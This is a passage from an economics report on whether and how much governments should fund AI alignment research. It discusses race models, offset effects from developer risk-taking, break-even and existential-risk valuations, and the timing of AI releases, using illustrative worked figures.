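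Stafford and Trager found that such a bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Small violations may matter little if large ones would require visible hiring and purchases. But in their baseline model, they assume both states agree on what counts as one discovery, which would be hard to settle in AI. They also assume the laggard will let its rival win the race. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world may refuse any offer from the leader.

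### When knowing who is ahead raises the risk

Sharing safety research, or letting inspectors check how a country uses its computing power, can reveal how capable its AI is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information usually makes teams less careful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that this result depends heavily on the extreme assumption that the team with even the smallest lead always wins.

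They give each of two competitors a chance of winning that rises more gradually with its lead. The decisiveness of the race is how steeply that chance rises. Under a common formula of this type, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 has an 88% chance of winning if decisiveness is 20 and a 62% chance if decisiveness is 5.

Competitors that learn they are far apart in capability have less reason to cut corners, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change the result. If they learn they are almost level, they may cut corners more, since a small advantage could decide the race. This second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, where public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes a disaster more likely than if each side knew only its own. In less decisive races, the first effect is stronger, and openness often makes the race safer.

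Emery and colleagues also vary how much of the overall risk comes from the loser of the race. For plausible values, the race becomes more dangerous as that share grows. The loser is usually the less capable competitor, which takes fewer precautions, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. An alignment programme that reaches only the leading country could therefore miss much of the danger.

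Nobody has measured how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. It would be very decisive if a single breakthrough gave its owner permanent control, and much less so if progress came steadily through many products and customers could switch between them. A funder can partly avoid the question by separating safety findings from information about progress. It could publish how a monitoring method works and how often it fails, and test the method on older systems that every country already knows about. Inspectors could assess the capability of unreleased systems and report only whether a country has kept its commitments.

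## Adding up the gains and costs

Once a funder has estimates of how much research a subsidy adds and how developers will respond, it can combine them. It starts with the fall in the probability of disaster if developers changed nothing, and multiplies it by one minus the offset share, since only that part survives their response. It multiplies the result by the loss a disaster would cause, adds the value to society of any extra capability, and subtracts the cost of public money. The change in welfare is

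*q*(1 − *o*)*D* + *V* − (1 + *t*)*G*

Here *q* is the fall in the probability of disaster if behaviour does not change, *o* is the share of that fall that is offset, *D* is the loss from a disaster, and *V* is the value of extra capability. *G* is the subsidy, and *t* is the tax distortion. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar.

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on alignment research, each dollar of tax causes 30 cents of economic distortion, a disaster would cost $50 trillion, and extra capability is worth nothing. (These figures are invented.) The research then costs society $1.3 billion. The table shows the net gain.

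| Fall in risk at unchanged behaviour | No offset | Offset share 50% | Offset share 90% | Offset share 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $48.7 billion | $23.7 billion | $3.7 billion | −$11.3 billion |
| 0.01 points | $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| 0.001 points | −$0.8 billion | −$1.05 billion | −$1.25 billion | −$1.4 billion |

In the top row, the subsidy pays for itself up to an offset share of about 97%. In the bottom row, it costs more than it saves even if developers don't respond at all, because the research prevents only $500 million of expected harm. If the offset share is above 100%, the subsidy increases expected harm, and a larger programme of the same kind increases it more.

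*q* should count only research that the subsidy adds. If developers would have done two thirds of the work anyway, the 0.1 points shrink to 0.033. But if developers use the money they save for something worth what it costs, the programme costs society only the $333 million of new research and the $300 million tax distortion. Its benefits then still exceed its costs as long as developers would have done no more than about 96% of the work anyway. If they put the savings into riskier systems, the funder has to count that extra risk too.

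A simple average of the possible offset shares can mislead a funder who is unsure which one applies. Suppose the research is equally likely to cut risk by 0.02 points with an offset share of 120%, or by 0.18 points with an offset share of 20%, because only the larger improvement takes developers to the performance ceiling. The average cut is 0.1 points and the average offset share is 70%, and using these averages gives a net gain of $13.7 billion. Calculating the net gain for each case and then averaging the results gives $33.7 billion, because the low offset share applies to the larger cut.

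The assumption that extra capability is worth nothing is harsh, because customers usually get something in return when developers trade safety for capability. At an offset share of 100%, the subsidy produces a net gain if the extra capability is worth more than $1.3 billion to society. At 120% in the top row, the threshold is $11.3 billion. The funder cannot use developers' profits for *V*, since a profit that one developer takes from another adds nothing to the total.

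### Working backwards from the cost

Nobody can estimate *q* with much confidence. In a break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies this method to a $10 billion proposal. According to a summary on the discussion website Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND examines whether a major national investment could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

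With the tax distortion and disaster loss from the earlier example, a $10 billion programme costs society $13 billion. To break even, it has to reduce the probability of disaster by 0.026 percentage points after developers respond. If the offset share is 80%, that requires a reduction of 0.13 points before they respond.

The programme might also pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. Suppose ordinary AI failures, such as wrong medical advice or leaked customer files, cost a country $100 billion a year, and the research stays useful for ten years. Ignoring interest, the programme breaks even if it prevents 1.3% of those losses. If greater trust in AI is also worth $500 million a year, for example because hospitals adopt a tool they had been avoiding, preventing 0.8% is enough. But businesses already have reason to pay to fix many of these failures, as Tsoy's model showed, so part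 of this benefit might occur without the programme.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national AI strategy, Jackson (2026) similarly subtracts the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption from AI's gains. Jackson uses four scenarios to explore how the size of these costs affects the net benefits, and argues that a modest advantage in resilience can build up over time. For example, if AI adds 1.2% a year to one economy but 1% to another because the second loses more to accidents, the gains after 20 years are about 27% and 22%.

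Resilience, such as a hospital's ability to keep working when its software fails, mainly reduces the loss from an accident, whereas alignment research mainly reduces its probability. If the chance of a $50 trillion disaster is 1%, preparations that cut the loss by 1% save $5 billion on average. Alignment research that lowers the probability from 1% to 0.99% saves the same amount.

This comparison matters because a programme can easily pass a break-even test when the possible loss is enormous. Nobody has shown that $10 billion of research would achieve even the required cut of 0.026 points. Many other programmes could have equally small thresholds, and the government still has to choose between them.

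### How much survival is worth

The possible loss is much larger than $50 trillion if AI could kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. That figure is based on how much people value avoiding small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

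At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through lower economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

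The comparison with the pandemic shows how much a society may sacrifice to avoid deaths. However, people knew during the pandemic that social distancing would slow infection, whereas nobody knows how much a given amount of alignment research reduces the risk from AI.

Jones then builds a model in which spending on safety leaves people less to consume but gives them a better chance of surviving. In most of the scenarios he considers, Jones finds that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post in an investment newsletter, puts the result of one main case at about four times what the US government spends on defence, and reports how it changes with the assumptions:

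| Change to that case | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Half the risk over the next ten years | 8.3% |
| Spending removes 20% of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| People also value the lives of their children and grandchildren | 29.5% |

Jones's model doesn't include developers taking more risks when safety improves. The second row shows roughly how much this could matter. If spending would halve the risk with developers' behaviour unchanged, but their extra risk-taking cancels 60% of that gain, the risk falls by only 20% and the best budget would be about 5.9% of GDP. If it cancelled the whole gain, the best budget would be zero.

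The best budget can be zero even when spending would reduce risk. In a much simpler invented example, output is $90,000 per person and people face a 1% risk of death over ten years. At most half of this risk is avoidable. Spending 1% of GDP a year for the ten years removes 63% of the avoidable part, and each further 1% removes 63% of what remains. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best budget is about 1.7% of GDP. An offset share of 60% lowers it to 0.8%. Above about 82%, the best budget is zero because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

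Jones's budget also covers more than alignment research. In his August 2025 slides, Jones distinguishes two versions of existential risk. In one, a person uses AI to cause harm, such as by designing an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. In the other, as Gilson (2026) describes it, AI resembles a superintelligent alien that wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Alignment research mainly addresses the second risk. Vaccines and controls on dangerous materials may be a better use of money against the first.

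In a $30 trillion economy, 1% of GDP is $300 billion a year, more than 8,000 times the Alignment Project's total fund. Goolsbee's findings suggest that much of such a sudden increase would go into higher pay. Jones's result is a good reason to expand the field's capacity, but it cannot show that $300 billion would be well spent next year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. At $10 million per life, a loss of $50 trillion equals the deaths of 5 million people, while the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Research that cuts the risk of that larger loss by 0.001 percentage points is worth $34 billion. At that value, the programme that failed in the bottom row of the first table would be worth funding up to an offset share of about 96%.

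### Releasing AI too early or too late

A subsidy can also change when AI arrives, so the funder needs to know whether earlier is better. Choi and colleagues study this with a two-period model. A developer can release its AI in the first period and learn at once whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period. Tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. If the developer releases an unsafe system, it causes a disaster, and the developer can then withdraw it to avoid further harm.

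Suppose a single developer has a system that, if safe, is worth $100 billion a year to society. It has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a disaster would cost $1.5 trillion. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, releasing it now is worth $30 billion to society over two years. Testing it for a year first is worth $60 billion if the tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, but only $22.5 billion if they catch 55%. Waiting a year gives up $90 billion in expected benefits, so testing first is better than releasing now only if the tests prevent more than $90 billion in expected harm.

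Better tests therefore make delay more valuable, which is an argument for funding them. Whether the developer waits depends on how much it gains and how much it would pay after a disaster. Suppose it earns $25 billion of the $100 billion in benefits, and the tests catch 80% of unsafe systems. It releases at once if it is liable for only $100 billion of the damage, and never releases if it is liable for the full $1.5 trillion, although society would gain from releasing after a test. Its choice is best for society if it pays a quarter of the damage, $375 billion, because it also receives a quarter of the benefits.

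Competition can upset this balance. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion a year in profits, and their systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. There is a 20% chance that they are unsafe, and tests are perfect. A disaster costs $450 billion in total, shared by the developers that have released their systems. If one developer releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps 70% of the market in the second period.

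If both developers wait to release, each expects to earn $40 billion. But if only one waits, it expects $24 billion and its rival expects $46 billion. Both therefore release immediately and expect $35 billion each, an outcome Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

If the first developer to release keeps only 60% of the market, neither has a reason to release first. But a developer that expects the other to release early does better by releasing early too. So they could both wait or both rush. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out, and find that this fear makes premature release much more widespread in their model.

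Developers can also wait longer than is good for them. Suppose the tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems, the developer that releases first keeps just 55% of the market, and there is a 24% chance that the shared design is unsafe. One early release would show whether both systems are safe. If one developer released early, the two would expect $44 billion between them, compared with $37 billion if both waited. But the first to release would get less than $10 billion of the $44 billion, so each waits for the other to go first.

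Free-riding delays release past the point that would maximize the developers' combined profits, but the delay can protect everyone else. When a disaster would do enough damage to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither developer releases in the first period.

Choi and colleagues leave out developers' own spending on safety, but their model suggests one way that alignment research could make disaster more likely. In the earlier example, tests are perfect and the first developer has a 70% market share. If the chance that the systems are unsafe is 25%, both developers wait for the tests, which catch any danger, so there is no disaster. If research cuts that chance to 20%, both release before testing, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. A rule requiring testing before release would prevent this.

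The race gets worse when developers' systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a developer that waits is more likely to face an established rival and has more to gain from going first. A funder that helps every developer adopt the same alignment method could make their systems more similar, and a flaw in the method would affect them all. Funding several approaches reduces that danger. Choi and colleagues also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, which could make AI systems more varied. They favour public support for openly available models too, because these reduce the advantage of being first. But they think direct rules on risky systems may be necessary when fear of missing out drives early release.

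### The value of a year

Suppose AI would eventually lead to treatments that save 100,000 American lives a year. Getting them a year earlier saves an additional 100,000 lives only once, because the treatments would have arrived the following year anyway. At $10 million per life, that is worth $1 trillion. A funder who ignored this benefit would count any acceleration of AI only as a cost.

If AI could also kill all 340 million Americans, raising that risk by about 0.03 percentage points would cause as many deaths on average as the 100,000 that a year's acceleration would prevent. If acceleration raised the risk by more than this, it would kill more people on average than it saved. Higher incomes from earlier AI would strengthen the case for speed. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent their lives altogether, while a year's delay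 would only bring them the benefits slightly later.

Economists disagree about the best pace partly because they make different assumptions about what society learns while it waits. In their review of earlier work, Choi and colleagues report that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favour gradual adoption that speeds up over time. Gans (2025) finds that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms and whether they can reverse them. A ban on using AI teaches people little if they can learn about its harms only through use, but learning that way is far too dangerous if one failure could be permanent. Jones (2024) found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The faster it does, the less sense it makes to risk lives for faster growth.

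A government can slow some AI development without slowing the rest. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing automated AI research would do more good than harm. They therefore want any restriction to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, while existing AI spreads at least as fast as before. They would also avoid rules that put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. For an alignment funder, helping hospitals use today's systems safely can therefore bring benefits sooner without necessarily speeding up the arrival of a more dangerous system.

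The funder also has to avoid counting acceleration twice. If its estimate of the change in risk already includes the effect of having less time to prepare, it should not subtract a separate penalty for speed. It should count the benefits of earlier use in *V*.

Delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. If alignment research lowers the chance of the disaster above by 0.01 percentage points a year, a year's delay saves 34,000 American lives on average but loses 100,000 because treatments arrive later. If better-funded research lowers the chance by 0.05 points a year, the delay saves 170,000. The subsidy in this example makes waiting worthwhile, but the benefit disappears if developers respond to the research by releasing sooner.
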